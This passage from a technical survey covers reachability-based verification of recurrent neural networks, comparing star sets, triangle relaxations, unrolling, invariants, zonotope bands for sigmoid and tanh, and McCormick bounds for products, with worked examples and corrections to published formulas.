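With 8 hidden units and 20 steps, the hidden layer alone could produce $2^{160}$ stars, more than $10^{48}$. The number of constraints in each star grows much more slowly. Each ReLU adds at most one constraint, so if each frame adds at most $k$, a star has at most $T(n + k) + p$ constraints after $T$ steps.

The toy network reaches the worst case, but many networks stay well below it because some combinations of signs cannot occur. Take two units that read the same input $x \in [-3, 3]$:

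$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

The first unit splits the set at $x = 0$. The second pre-activation is always negative on the half with $x \le 0$, so only the other half splits again, giving three stars instead of four.

### The triangle relaxation

The cheaper method never splits. When pre-activation $x_i$ can have either sign, the verifier replaces the output of the ReLU with a new predicate variable $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ and adds three constraints:

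$$\alpha_{\text{new}} \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_{\text{new}} \ge x_i, \qquad \alpha_{\text{new}} \le \frac{u}{u - l}\,(x_i - l).$$

The permitted values, plotted against $x_i$, fill the triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and the graph of ReLU runs along two of its sides. No smaller convex set contains the graph, so the triangle is at least as tight as the relaxations used with zonotopes and DeepPoly-style bounds. Each step adds at most $n$ variables and $3n$ constraints, and the whole set of hidden states stays in one star.

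On the toy network, the relaxed analysis gives upper bounds of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 on $h_1, \dots, h_5$, the same as the exact analysis. It uses one star with ten variables instead of 32 stars with five variables each.

The relaxation does worse on the two-unit example. The true value of $y_1 - y_2$ is 0 for negative $x$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 1$, the triangle for $y_1$ allows any value from 1 to 2, while the one for $y_2$ allows 0, so the relaxed maximum is 2. If a classifier's margin were $1.5 - (y_1 - y_2)$, the exact method would find a minimum of 0.5 and certify the input, while the relaxed method would find −0.5 and return "unknown". Each triangle is as tight as it can be for its own unit. The relaxation is loose because both units depend on $x$, and the two triangles together allow pairs $(y_1, y_2)$ that no single $x$ produces.

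Constructing the triangle requires the bounds $l$ and $u$, and computing them exactly requires solving two linear programs per unit. Tran and colleagues therefore introduce a relaxation factor, RF, between 0 and 1. At RF = 0, the verifier solves linear programs for every unit of uncertain sign, and at RF = 1 it uses only quick estimates. For values in between, it estimates all the ranges, ranks the uncertain units by the size of their triangles, and solves linear programs for the highest-ranked ones. Every setting is sound because the larger triangles produced by looser bounds still contain the graph of ReLU.

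The published algorithm differs from this description in several details. It selects the top $\mathrm{RF} \times N$ of the $N$ uncertain units for linear programs, which would be none at RF = 0 and all at RF = 1. The number should be $(1 - \mathrm{RF}) \times N$, which fits the reported results because RF = 1 is almost always the fastest setting.

The ranking score is also not the area it is meant to be. The paper uses $\tfrac{1}{2}u(u - l)$, but the triangle has a base of length $-l$ and a height of $u$, so its area is $-\tfrac{1}{2}lu$. The two can order units differently:

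| Range of the pre-activation | Published score | Area of the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 4]$ | 10 | 2 |
| $[-4, 2]$ | 6 | 4 |

The published score ranks the first unit higher, although its triangle is half the size of the second unit's. A poor ranking wastes linear programs but does not affect soundness.

The pseudocode contains a third slip, which would be serious if it were also in the code. The upper constraint, written in terms of the star's weights, should have the constant $\gamma(c_i - l)$ on its right-hand side, where $\gamma = u/(u - l)$ and $c_i$ is entry $i$ of the centre. The pseudocode has $\gamma l (1 - c_i)$ instead. For $c_i = 0$, $l = -3$ and $u = 3$, that constant would force the output to be at most 0 when the input is 3, which excludes the true output of 3. It is probably a misprint, since a set built this way would often be empty or far too small, but anyone reimplementing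 the method from the paper should rederive the constraint.

### Unrolling and invariants

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) presents RNSVerify, one of two earlier tools used for comparison. RNSVerify unrolls a recurrent network in either of two ways. With "input on start", the first layer multiplies every frame by $W$, and later layers carry each result until it is needed. With "input on demand", the layers carry the raw frames and multiply each one by $W$ only at its own step. Both versions compute exactly the same outputs as the recurrent network on sequences of the chosen length.

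RNSVerify then writes the unrolled network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on which side of zero its input is on. A solver looks for values that satisfy the network's constraints and violate the property. If none exist, the property holds. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample. The method is sound and complete.

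Akintunde and colleagues test the method on a recurrent controller with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. The controller acts at every step, so the program has to include an unrolled network for each successive length. At eight steps, input on start needs 11,130 variables and 13,881 constraints, while input on demand needs 4,970 and 6,181. Solving takes 240 to 693 seconds with input on start and about 0.7 seconds with input on demand. The tool also found a fault in the controller. When the pendulum started upright and at rest, the controller pushed the same way three times in a row and let the pendulum fall past the permitted angle.

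The exact star method does not build the unrolled network, but it must still handle the same combinations of ReLU signs. It computes one star for each combination that can occur, while a solver applied to the unrolled network searches through the combinations and can discard many at once. Both approaches are still exponential in the worst case.

The tool of Jacoby and colleagues, RnnVerify, replaces the whole sequence with a single snapshot. It treats the old hidden state as an extra input to an ordinary network of almost the same size, adds one more input for the time $t$, and bounds each old hidden value by straight lines in $t$:

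$$\alpha_l\,(t - 1) \;\le\; h_{t-1} \;\le\; \alpha_u\,(t - 1).$$

Here $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_u$ are fixed slopes, not weights of a star. Such a bound is an inductive invariant if it holds at the first step and if, whenever it holds at one step, it also holds at the next.

For the toy network, RnnVerify can use the bound $h_{t-1} \le 3(t - 1)$. The bound holds at $t = 1$, where the hidden state is 0. If it holds at step $t$, the new state is at most $3(t - 1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the same bound one step later. With this bound and $t \le 5$, the snapshot network outputs at most 15, so the property holds. An ordinary feed-forward verifier can check both the bound and the property, and the size of the problem does not depend on the number of steps. In one test, RnnVerify solved a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

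The difficulty is finding good slopes. With one hidden unit, RnnVerify can use binary search, loosening the bound if it fails the inductive check and tightening it if it passes but does not prove the property. With several units in a layer, the slopes depend on one another, because raising the bound on one unit can invalidate the proof for another. Jacoby and colleagues then use a mixed-integer program to find slopes that pass the check together, and add constraints that force tighter ones if the first set does not prove the property.

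Even with the best slopes, the bounds may be too loose, because they widen in proportion to $t$ while hidden values usually do not grow much over time. The bounds also put each hidden unit in a separate interval, which discards any relation between units. A star keeps those relations but needs more variables and constraints at every step.

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues combine set propagation with another kind of invariant in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*. Their networks imitate subjects in a neuroscience experiment who watch moving dots and report whether they drift left or right. The sequence has 110 steps but only three phases: waiting, watching and responding. The network operates the same way throughout each phase, so the verifier can look for a region of hidden states that the network cannot leave in one more step. Such a region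 stays valid for as long as the phase lasts and does not widen with time.

Before that point, the method propagates polytopes exactly up to some depth and approximately afterwards. If the approximation is too coarse to prove a property, the method refines it and tries again. One property it tries to prove is that a single strong signal in the wrong direction cannot overturn otherwise consistent evidence. Zhang and colleagues chose general polytopes over stars because existing software handles them and because several polytopes are easier to merge into one convex set, which helps build invariants. Their approach relies on small networks with few phases, and they train the networks to be easy to verify.

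### Results on speaker-recognition networks

Tran and colleagues reuse Jacoby and colleagues' benchmark of six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each network $N_{a,b}$ reads frames of 40 numbers and has $a$ units in its first recurrent layer and $b$ in its second, if there is one, followed by five feedforward layers of 32 ReLU units each. Each of the 25 inputs is a random vector repeated at every time step, and the perturbation can change each entry of each frame independently by up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Testing sequence lengths from 2 to 20 gives $6 \times 25 \times 19 = 2{,}850$ queries. Repeated random vectors are a poor substitute for speech, so the results are better evidence about the verifiers than about the robustness of speaker recognition.

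The exact method ran only on a seventh, smaller network with one recurrent layer. Its cost varied enormously between inputs. At 20 steps, ten of the 25 inputs still had a single star and took at most 0.03 seconds each. The most expensive input developed as follows:

| Steps | Stars | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 34 | 1.21 |
| 15 | 377 | 19.17 |
| 20 | 4,181 | 377.53 |

These counts are all Fibonacci numbers, spaced five places apart. One would expect this pattern if each split produced one star that splits again at the next step and one that splits the step after. The number of stars would then grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step, which is far below the worst case but still exponential. If the pattern continued, 40 steps would produce more than 63 million stars. For sequences of 20 steps, the exact method was about ten times faster on average than RNSVerify.

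On the six larger networks, Tran and colleagues ran only the relaxed method. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs were proved robust at 20 steps, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

| Network | RnnVerify | Stars, RF = 0 | Stars, RF = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N_{2,0}$ | 25 (4.98) | 23 (0.08) | 23 (0.05) |
| $N_{2,2}$ | 25 (8.31) | 9 (91.68) | 6 (0.28) |
| $N_{4,0}$ | 12 (150.75) | 25 (0.13) | 24 (0.05) |
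| $N_{4,2}$ | 15 (14.07) | 18 (14.28) | 15 (0.33) |
| $N_{4,4}$ | 8 (2.61) | 21 (509.02) | 12 (0.43) |
| $N_{8,0}$ | 2 (14.37) | 17 (10.60) | 9 (0.07) |

Stars did best on networks with a single recurrent layer. On $N_{4,0}$ they proved about twice as many inputs robust as RnnVerify did, in roughly a thousandth of the time. A second recurrent layer made them much slower, and on $N_{2,2}$ they proved only 9 inputs robust where RnnVerify reported 25. If the verifier also used Minkowski sums in the second layer, lost dependency may explain part of the lower count, although some of the inputs may not be robust.

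Full relaxation is always fast because the verifier then solves no linear programs. An intermediate setting does not always save time. On $N_{4,4}$ at ten steps, RF = 0 proved 25 inputs in 4.17 seconds, while RF = 0.5 proved 23 in 6.58 seconds. This is probably because looser ranges leave the signs of more units undetermined. Each of those units adds a variable and three constraints to the remaining linear programs.

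Over all 2,850 queries, Tran and colleagues report 2,463 proofs with RF = 0, 1,978 with RF = 1, and 2,191 for RnnVerify. The RnnVerify figure appears to be wrong. Jacoby and colleagues, who developed RnnVerify, report 1,919 proofs (67 percent), and the RnnVerify counts in Tran and colleagues' own tables add up to about 1,918. With the lower figure, stars at RF = 0 prove about 28 percent more queries than RnnVerify instead of the stated 12.5 percent, and even full relaxation (RF = 1) proves slightly more instead of 9.7 percent fewer. The comparison still assumes that RnnVerify's proofs are correct, which the exact method's results give reason to doubt.

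### Conflicting verdicts on the small network

Jacoby and colleagues had tested RnnVerify and RNSVerify on the small network, and both tools reported that it was robust on every query. The exact star method, however, found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. For one of them, a permitted perturbation changes the prediction from speaker 1 to speaker 10. The relaxed star method returned "unknown" for the same cases, as it should if they are not robust.

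Part of the conflict could come from a difference between the queries. Jacoby and colleagues check only whether the class with the second-highest score can overtake the predicted class, while Tran and colleagues check whether any class can. Only Tran and colleagues would count a sequence in which the third-placed class wins as a failure. But the runner-up's score starts closest to the predicted class's, so it would be surprising if this difference explained all 12 inputs.

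Tran and colleagues also raised $\varepsilon$ to 1, a hundred times the original value, and RnnVerify still declared the network robust for all 25 inputs. This result is harder to explain away, and it suggests an error in the tool or in how it encodes the queries. Jacoby and colleagues mention numerical instability in either the mixed-integer solver or the feed-forward verifier, but only to explain a few irregular counts on the larger networks. However, RNSVerify, which is complete by design, agreed with RnnVerify, and this agreement is some evidence against the star results.

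Tran and colleagues plot the output ranges for one set of counterexamples but do not report running the network on individual sequences. Running it on the 12 inputs and checking whether the runner-up class won would show which verdicts are wrong. Until then, RnnVerify's score of 25 out of 25 on $N_{2,0}$ and $N_{2,2}$ is weak evidence that stars are less precise on those networks.

### Networks in a feedback loop

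The exact recursion requires every frame to be independent of the past. This fails in a feedback loop, where each step's output becomes the next step's input. No new variables enter after the first step, so the old hidden state and the new input both depend on the same starting point $x_1$. A Minkowski sum would combine a hidden state from one starting point with an input from another.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* replaces the sum with an operation called the constrained product. This operation combines the two sets into a set of pairs and keeps a single copy of the weights and equations they have in common, so both members of a pair come from the same $x_1$. The method represents the sets as hybrid zonotopes, in which some weights can be restricted to −1 and 1. Each ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign adds one such binary weight,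 four continuous weights and three equations.

The method also keeps the pairs $(x_1, x_t)$ of starting and later states. We can restrict $x_1$ to a starting set to find the states reachable from it, or restrict $x_t$ to an unsafe region to find the starting points that lead there. The latter is useful for constructing failures. Checking safety forwards over $T$ steps requires solving $T - 1$ mixed-integer programs.

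The verifier limits computation by capping the number of binary weights. It first computes rough bounds for every ReLU at every step and ranks all the uncertain ones together by the true triangle area, $-\tfrac{1}{2}lu$. The highest-ranked units, up to the cap, keep their binary weights. For the rest, the verifier lets the weight take any value between −1 and 1, which replaces the exact graph of ReLU with the triangle. The star method ranks units within one layer at one step, but this ranking covers the whole sequence, so the verifier can treat ReLUs exactly at the steps where the triangles are largest. Raising the cap never enlarges the set, and the result is exact once the cap covers every uncertain ReLU.

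The main numerical example models two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 hidden units imitates the carts' physics, and another with 8 imitates their controller. There are 3, 5, 6 and 9 uncertain ReLUs at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5. A cap of 9 gives the exact reachable sets, and a cap of 2 gives visibly larger sets that contain them. The method also recovers the starting states from which the carts enter a chosen unsafe region at step 5. These results apply to real carts only as far as the trained model of them is accurate.

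Nine binary weights allow at most 512 combinations, which any modern solver can handle. The paper gives no running times and no comparison with stars, so the example shows that the construction works but not how far it scales. The speaker-recognition networks, with 20 steps and five further ReLU layers, would be a harder test.

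## Bounding sigmoid, tanh and products one operation at a time

The exact methods for ReLU layers split a set at zero and treat ReLU as linear on each piece. This does not work for LSTM and GRU layers, because sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere and the product of two uncertain numbers is not linear either.

A star with a single weight shows the problem. Let its two entries be $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, with $\alpha \in [-1, 1]$, so the star is a line segment. If $t = \tanh\alpha$, then $\tanh 2\alpha = 2t/(1 + t^2)$, so tanh turns the segment into the curve of points $(t,\; 2t/(1+t^2))$, which has no straight stretch. Stars are convex, so any star with more than one point contains a line segment. Only single-point stars therefore fit inside the curve, and no finite number of them covers it. Products can also bend a segment into a curve. For example, multiplying $(\alpha, \alpha)$ elementwise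 by $(1, \alpha)$ gives the parabola $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$.

Hybrid zonotopes cannot represent sigmoid and tanh exactly, because they are finite unions of convex polytopes. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems With Nonlinear Plant* (2023) therefore over-approximates both functions. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) gives exact star methods for hard tanh and hard sigmoid, which are piecewise-linear substitutes for the curves. An LSTM built from these substitutes would still multiply uncertain vectors, so the analysis of its steps would not be exact.

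The range of a single output entry is $[\phi(l), \phi(u)]$, where $\phi$ is sigmoid or tanh and $[l, u]$ is the range of the pre-activation. The hard part is preserving the relation between the output and everything else that depends on the same weights.

### A parallel band for zonotopes

For a zonotope, the verifier replaces the curve with a straight line and covers the error with one new generator. It picks a slope $\lambda$, an offset $\mu$ and a half-width $\delta$ such that $|\phi(x) - \lambda x - \mu| \le \delta$ for every $x$ in $[l, u]$, and sets

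$$y = \lambda x + \mu + \delta\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{new}} \in [-1, 1].$$

The pre-activation $x$ is a combination of earlier weights, so $y$ keeps those weights, scaled by $\lambda$. For every $x$, some value of $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ gives exactly $\phi(x)$, so the result is sound. For a fixed slope $\lambda$, the best $\mu$ is halfway between the smallest and largest values of $\phi(x) - \lambda x$, and $\delta$ is half the distance between them.

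In 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented the zonotope verifier DeepZ, which uses the smaller of the two endpoint slopes, $\lambda = \min(\phi'(l), \phi'(u))$. An S-shaped curve is never flatter inside the interval than at its flatter end. The difference $\phi(x) - \lambda x$ therefore never decreases, and its extremes lie at the endpoints:

$$\delta = \tfrac12\big(\phi(u) - \phi(l) - \lambda(u - l)\big), \qquad \mu = \tfrac12\big(\phi(u) + \phi(l) - \lambda(u + l)\big).$$

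For tanh on $[-1, 1]$, the endpoint value is $\tanh 1 \approx 0.762$ and the slope there is $1 - 0.762^2 \approx 0.420$. The band is $0.420x \pm 0.342$, which gives the exact output range $[-0.762, 0.762]$. The paper's formula for $\delta$ is missing a pair of brackets, so it halves only $\phi(u)$. Implementing the formula as printed would be unsound, because it gives $\delta \approx 0.302$ here and the band would reach only 0.722 at $x = 1$, below the true value of 0.762.

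The other common choice is the slope of the chord, the line through the two endpoints of the curve. *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses it for tanh. On $[-1, 1]$ the chord has slope 0.7616. The gap between curve and chord is largest where the curve has the same slope as the chord, so

$$1 - \tanh^2 x = \lambda, \qquad \tanh x = \pm\sqrt{1 - \lambda} \approx \pm 0.4883, \qquad x \approx \pm 0.5338.$$

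The half-width is $0.4883 - 0.7616 \cdot 0.5338 \approx 0.082$. The band $0.762x \pm 0.082$ is about a quarter as thick as DeepZ's, but its range, $[-0.843, 0.843]$, is wider.

*PaRoT* (2020) gives a closed form for the points where the sigmoid has slope $\lambda$. With $Y = e^{-x}$, the slope is $Y/(1 + Y)^2$, so setting it equal to $\lambda$ gives a quadratic in $Y$. A tanh band also converts directly to a sigmoid band, because $\sigma(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(x/2)$. For example, the chord band for tanh on $[-1, 1]$ becomes $0.5 + 0.190x \pm 0.041$ for the sigmoid on $[-2, 2]$.

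The chord does not always give the thinnest band. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, find the thinnest one by computing the convex hull of the curve and measuring its greatest vertical extent. When the interval lies on one side of zero, this band has the chord's slope. On $[-1, 1]$ their method gives a steeper band, about $0.816x \pm 0.055$, with range $[-0.871, 0.871]$.

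The choice of slope affects later layers. Suppose two units both compute $\tanh x$ from the same $x \in [-1, 1]$, and the next layer takes their difference or their sum. Each unit gets its own new generator.

| Slope | Half-width | Range of $\tanh x$ | Difference of two units | Sum of two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.420 (endpoint) | 0.342 | ±0.762 | ±0.683 | ±1.523 |
| 0.762 (chord) | 0.082 | ±0.843 | ±0.163 | ±1.687 |
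| 0.816 (thinnest) | 0.055 | ±0.871 | ±0.109 | ±1.742 |
| True values | – | ±0.762 | 0 | ±1.523 |

A thin band is better when later layers subtract quantities that depend on the same inputs, because the linear parts cancel and only the new generators remain. The endpoint slope is better when the numerical range matters most, such as when the output enters a product whose error grows with the ranges of its factors.

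Jordan and Dimakis call earlier bounds for smooth functions unnecessarily loose. They are right that DeepZ's band is thicker than necessary, but it is the smallest one that keeps the output range exact, as Singh and colleagues require. Affine arithmetic, the older technique behind the zonotope rules, offers the same choice between an exact range and a thinner band. Stolfi and Figueiredo present it as a more accurate alternative to interval arithmetic that stores more information about how computed quantities relate to the input. INTLAB's *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package* has a "Min-Range" mode, which corresponds to the endpoint slope, and a "Chebyshev" mode, which minimises the error. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that richer set descriptions allow more such incomparable relaxations, and that it is hard to predict which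 will do well in practice.

### Combining a band with a box

A verifier can also use a thin band and store the exact output range alongside it. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) does this for recurrent networks with a pair of zonotopes. The main one uses the chord band, and the second is a box built from the output range $[\phi(l), \phi(u)]$. Whenever the verifier needs the range of an entry, it computes one from each zonotope and keeps the tighter bounds. The main zonotope still carries the shared weights from layer to layer.

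They tested this on movie reviews, with every frame perturbed. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units, the share of test reviews they could prove robust rose from 6.80 to 14.81 percent, with almost no change in running time. For a GRU of the same size, it rose only from 17.38 to 17.83 percent. They attribute the difference to the LSTM having more nonlinear operations. The baseline was the chord band alone, so the experiment does not show how much the box would help when combined with DeepZ's slope, which already keeps each function's output range exact.

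Zhang, Du and colleagues took the chord band from *Cert-RNN*, an earlier zonotope verifier for recurrent networks. They describe the band's two lines as the closest possible parallel pair, but this is false for some intervals around zero, including $[-1, 1]$. *Cert-RNN* claims that its tanh relaxation is tighter than DeepZ's. On $[-1, 1]$, its band is thinner than DeepZ's, but its output range is wider.

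### Tangents and chords for stars

A star can hold several linear constraints on the same output, so it does not have to settle for two parallel lines. In 2023, Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues, in *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, gave rules for sigmoid and tanh. The verifier replaces the output with a new predicate variable $y$ and adds constraints that depend on where the interval $[l, u]$ lies:

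| Interval | $y$ is at least | $y$ is at most | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l \ge 0$ | the chord | the tangents at $l$ and $u$ | 3 |
| $u \le 0$ | the tangents at $l$ and $u$ | the chord | 3 |
| $l < 0 < u$ | a flat line through the left endpoint; a steep line through the right one | a flat line through the right endpoint; a steep line through the left one | 4 |

The first two cases work because both functions bend downwards for positive inputs and upwards for negative ones. A curve that bends downwards lies above its chords and below its tangents, and the reverse holds for one that bends upwards. (The paper's proof swaps the words "convex" and "concave", but its formulas are right.)

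In the third case, the two flat lines are the edges of DeepZ's band. To construct the lower steep line, the verifier follows the lower flat line until it meets the tangent to the curve at 0, and connects that meeting point to the right endpoint of the curve. For tanh on $[-1, 1]$, the flat line $0.420x - 0.342$ meets the tangent $y = x$ at about $(-0.589, -0.589)$. The line from there to $(1, 0.762)$ is approximately $0.850x - 0.088$. By symmetry, the upper steep line is $0.850x + 0.088$. The star therefore stores both

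$$|y - 0.420x| \le 0.342 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |y - 0.850x| \le 0.088.$$

Each unit adds one predicate variable $y$, three or four linear constraints, and the bounds $\phi(l) \le y \le \phi(u)$. The bounds already follow from the constraints, but storing them helps because quick range estimates use only the variables' bounds. If $l = u$, the output is a known constant and nothing is added. The triangle relaxation of ReLU adds a similar number of variables and constraints, but only for units whose input sign is uncertain, while a sigmoid or tanh unit adds them at every step where its input is uncertain at all.

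A star's region can be larger than a zonotope's. On $[-1, 1]$, the region between the star's four lines has an area of 0.28 in the plane of $x$ and $y$, while DeepZ's band covers 1.37, the chord band 0.33 and the thinnest band 0.22. The star's steep lines are slightly steeper than necessary. The best steep lines pass through one endpoint and touch the curve at another point, but finding that point requires solving an equation numerically, which the star's rule is designed to avoid. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* describes such tangents in another verifier, CROWN, and notes that they give more precise bounds than DeepZ when the interval contains zero. Replacing the star's steep lines with these tangents would reduce its area to 0.19, close to the 0.18 of the curve's convex hull.

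The paper shows the effect of the extra lines on a small network with two inputs in $[-1, 1]$, two tanh units and two outputs. With only the flat lines, the computed range of the first output is $[-0.21, 0.21]$. Adding the steep lines narrows it to $[-0.15, 0.15]$, while the true range is about $[-0.12, 0.12]$. The bounds on the second output do not improve.

Choi and colleagues then compared their methods on feed-forward image classifiers. The star method with linear programs certified the most images but was the slowest. A variant keeps the same constraints but computes ranges by substitution, as DeepPoly does, instead of by linear programming. It ran 51 times faster on average than the full star method and certified up to 40 percent more images than DeepPoly. On handwritten digits, the full method certified at most 17 percent more images than the variant. The slow step is therefore computing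 the ranges, and the verifier keeps much of the precision when it uses a faster way to compute them.

### What saturation does to the bounds

Sigmoid and tanh saturate, meaning they are almost flat for large inputs. If the whole input interval lies in a flat part, every relaxation works well. For example, when $x$ ranges over $[3, 5]$, $\tanh x$ stays between 0.995 and 1.000, so an input interval of width 2 gives an output interval of width about 0.005. A gate with such an input is nearly constant, so multiplying by it is nearly linear.

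A wide interval that reaches both flat parts has the opposite effect. On $[-5, 5]$, the endpoint slope is only 0.0002 and the half-width is 0.999. The range is still exact, but the output is practically a new variable in $[-1, 1]$, independent of the input. The chord band, $0.200x \pm 0.606$, keeps more of the dependence on the input, but its range is $[-1.606, 1.606]$, while tanh stays within $[-1, 1]$.

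Such impossible values are especially harmful in a gate. The corresponding chord band for a sigmoid on $[-10, 10]$ allows values from −0.30 to 1.30. A forget gate of 1.30 would amplify the old cell state, which no real gate can do, and a negative one would reverse its sign. The verifier would then carry these errors into the next step.

A star handles this case better. For tanh on $[-5, 5]$, its flat lines keep the output between −1 and 1, and its sloped lines, about $0.333x \pm 0.666$, also bound the output in terms of the input.

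Saturation can also cause numerical problems. Choi and colleagues report that floating-point errors in the linear-programming solver sometimes make a star appear empty. This is likely a risk when a curve is almost straight, because its tangents and chord then enclose a very thin region. An empty star intersects no unsafe region, so it appears to prove any property. DeepZ guards against rounding errors by storing each coefficient as a small interval and rounding its ends outwards.

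### The product of two zonotope entries

Let $x$ and $y$ be two uncertain numbers written with the same list of weights:

$$x = x_0 + \sum_i x_i\epsilon_i, \qquad y = y_0 + \sum_i y_i\epsilon_i.$$

Multiplying out gives

$$xy = x_0y_0 + \sum_i (x_0y_i + y_0x_i)\,\epsilon_i + \Big(\sum_i x_i\epsilon_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j y_j\epsilon_j\Big).$$

The first two terms have the form a zonotope requires. The last term is quadratic, but its absolute value is at most $r_x r_y$, where $r_x = \sum_i |x_i|$ and $r_y = \sum_j |y_j|$ are the half-widths of the two ranges. The simplest product rule keeps the linear terms and replaces the quadratic one with $r_x r_y\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}$. An elementwise product of two vectors therefore adds at most one new generator per entry. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that multiplication is exact for polynomial zonotopes, which can store terms such as $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$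 directly.

Now multiply two independent numbers that both range over $[1, 3]$. With $x = 2 + \epsilon_1$ and $y = 2 + \epsilon_2$, the rule gives

$$xy \in 4 + 2\epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2 + \epsilon_3,$$

which ranges over $[-1, 9]$. The true range is $[1, 9]$, and plain interval arithmetic gets it right. The zonotope reaches −1 by setting all three weights to −1, but when $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are both −1, the quadratic term they stand for is $+1$. The error is another case of lost dependency, because $\epsilon_3$ replaces $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$ but varies independently of both.

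A different choice of coefficients gives the zonotope $5 + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + 2\epsilon_3$, which also contains every product and has the exact range $[1, 9]$. But its linear terms are half as large and its new generator is twice as large, so less of the uncertainty can cancel later. This is the same trade-off as between the endpoint slope and the chord.

Jordan and Dimakis also multiply a zonotope by a box, fitting a parallel band to the possible products. With $y$ as the box, their construction gives $4 + 2\epsilon_1 + 3\epsilon_3$ in this example. The range is again $[-1, 9]$, but the result no longer contains the weight of $y$.

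### The McCormick envelope

A star can use the McCormick envelope, a standard relaxation from optimization that consists of four linear inequalities. Suppose $x \in [l_x, u_x]$ and $y \in [l_y, u_y]$, and let $z$ stand for $xy$. The differences $x - l_x$, $u_x - x$, $y - l_y$ and $u_y - y$ are never negative, so the product of any two of them isn't either. Expanding $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$ gives the first line below, and the other three pairings of an $x$-difference with a $y$-difference give the rest:

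$$\begin{aligned}
z &\ge l_x y + l_y x - l_x l_y\\
z &\ge u_x y + u_y x - u_x u_y\\
z &\le u_x y + l_y x - u_x l_y\\
z &\le l_x y + u_y x - l_x u_y
\end{aligned}$$

The verifier adds $z$ as a predicate variable and writes $x$ and $y$ in terms of the star's existing weights, so each product costs one variable and four constraints. When $x$ and $y$ can take any pair of values in their box, no smaller convex set contains all the triples $(x, y, xy)$. For two independent factors in $[1, 3]$, the inequalities become

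$$z \ge x + y - 1, \qquad z \ge 3x + 3y - 9, \qquad z \le x + 3y - 3, \qquad z \le 3x + y - 3,$$

and $z$ ranges over $[1, 9]$, as it should. The improvement over the simple zonotope rule comes from the corners. At $x = y = 1$ the envelope allows only $z = 1$, while the zonotope allows anything from −1 to 1. In the centre, at $x = y = 2$, both allow $[3, 5]$ although the product is 4. Pal and Johnson use a product rule of their own for stars in LSTM layers.

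### When the factors depend on each other

Suppose both factors are the same variable, $x = 2 + \epsilon$. The true product is $x^2 = 4 + 4\epsilon + \epsilon^2$. The simple zonotope rule replaces $\epsilon^2$ with a new weight in $[-1, 1]$ and again obtains $[-1, 9]$. A square is never negative, so $\epsilon^2$ lies in $[0, 1]$. A more careful rule can therefore use $4.5 + 4\epsilon + 0.5\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}$, which halves the new generator and raises the lower end of the range to 0. An abstract in *Milan Hladík's Publications* describes an algorithm that finds the smallest possible error for products of reduced affine forms in time proportional to their length. Reduced affine forms are a variant of affine arithmetic designed to limit the growth in the number of weights.

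With $y = x$, the McCormick inequalities become $z \ge 2x - 1$, $z \ge 6x - 9$ and $z \le 4x - 3$. The first two are the tangents to the parabola at 1 and 3, and the third is the chord between those points. The range is still $[1, 9]$, which is exact, but the envelope loses part of the relation between $z$ and $x$. If a later layer computes $z - 4x$, the true range is $[-4, -3]$, but the star gives $[-5, -3]$. The careful zonotope rule gives the exact range here because the linear terms cancel. A verifier that detects the equal factors could get the same range with the star by adding the tangent at 2, $z \ge 4x - 4$.

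The effect of dependence on the range varies from case to case:

| Factors | True range | Intervals | Simple zonotope rule | McCormick star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, both in $[1, 3]$ | $[1, 9]$ | $[1, 9]$ | $[-1, 9]$ | $[1, 9]$ |
| $x$ and $x$, in $[1, 3]$ | $[1, 9]$ | $[1, 9]$ | $[-1, 9]$ | $[1, 9]$ |
| $x$ and $4 - x$, in $[1, 3]$ | $[3, 4]$ | $[1, 9]$ | $[3, 5]$ | $[3, 5]$ |
| $x$ and $x$, in $[-1, 1]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |

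When one factor rises as the other falls, zonotopes and stars bound the product far better than intervals do. When a variable that can be negative is squared, none of the three methods shows that the result cannot be negative.

In a gated layer, the verifier must combine these rules. Consider a gate $\sigma(x)$ with $x \in [-2, 2]$ that scales a candidate $\tanh(y)$ with $y \in [-1, 1]$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent. The true product lies in $[-0.671, 0.671]$. Using chord bands for both functions and then the simple product rule gives $[-0.777, 0.777]$. Using endpoint slopes instead gives the exact range, because the gate's range is exact and the candidate is centred at zero. But the linear term in $y$ is only $0.210y$, compared with $0.381y$ for the chords, so less of the product can cancel against other terms in $y$. *Cert-RNN* instead fits planes to the whole product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$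 at once.

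## Bounding a gate product in one piece

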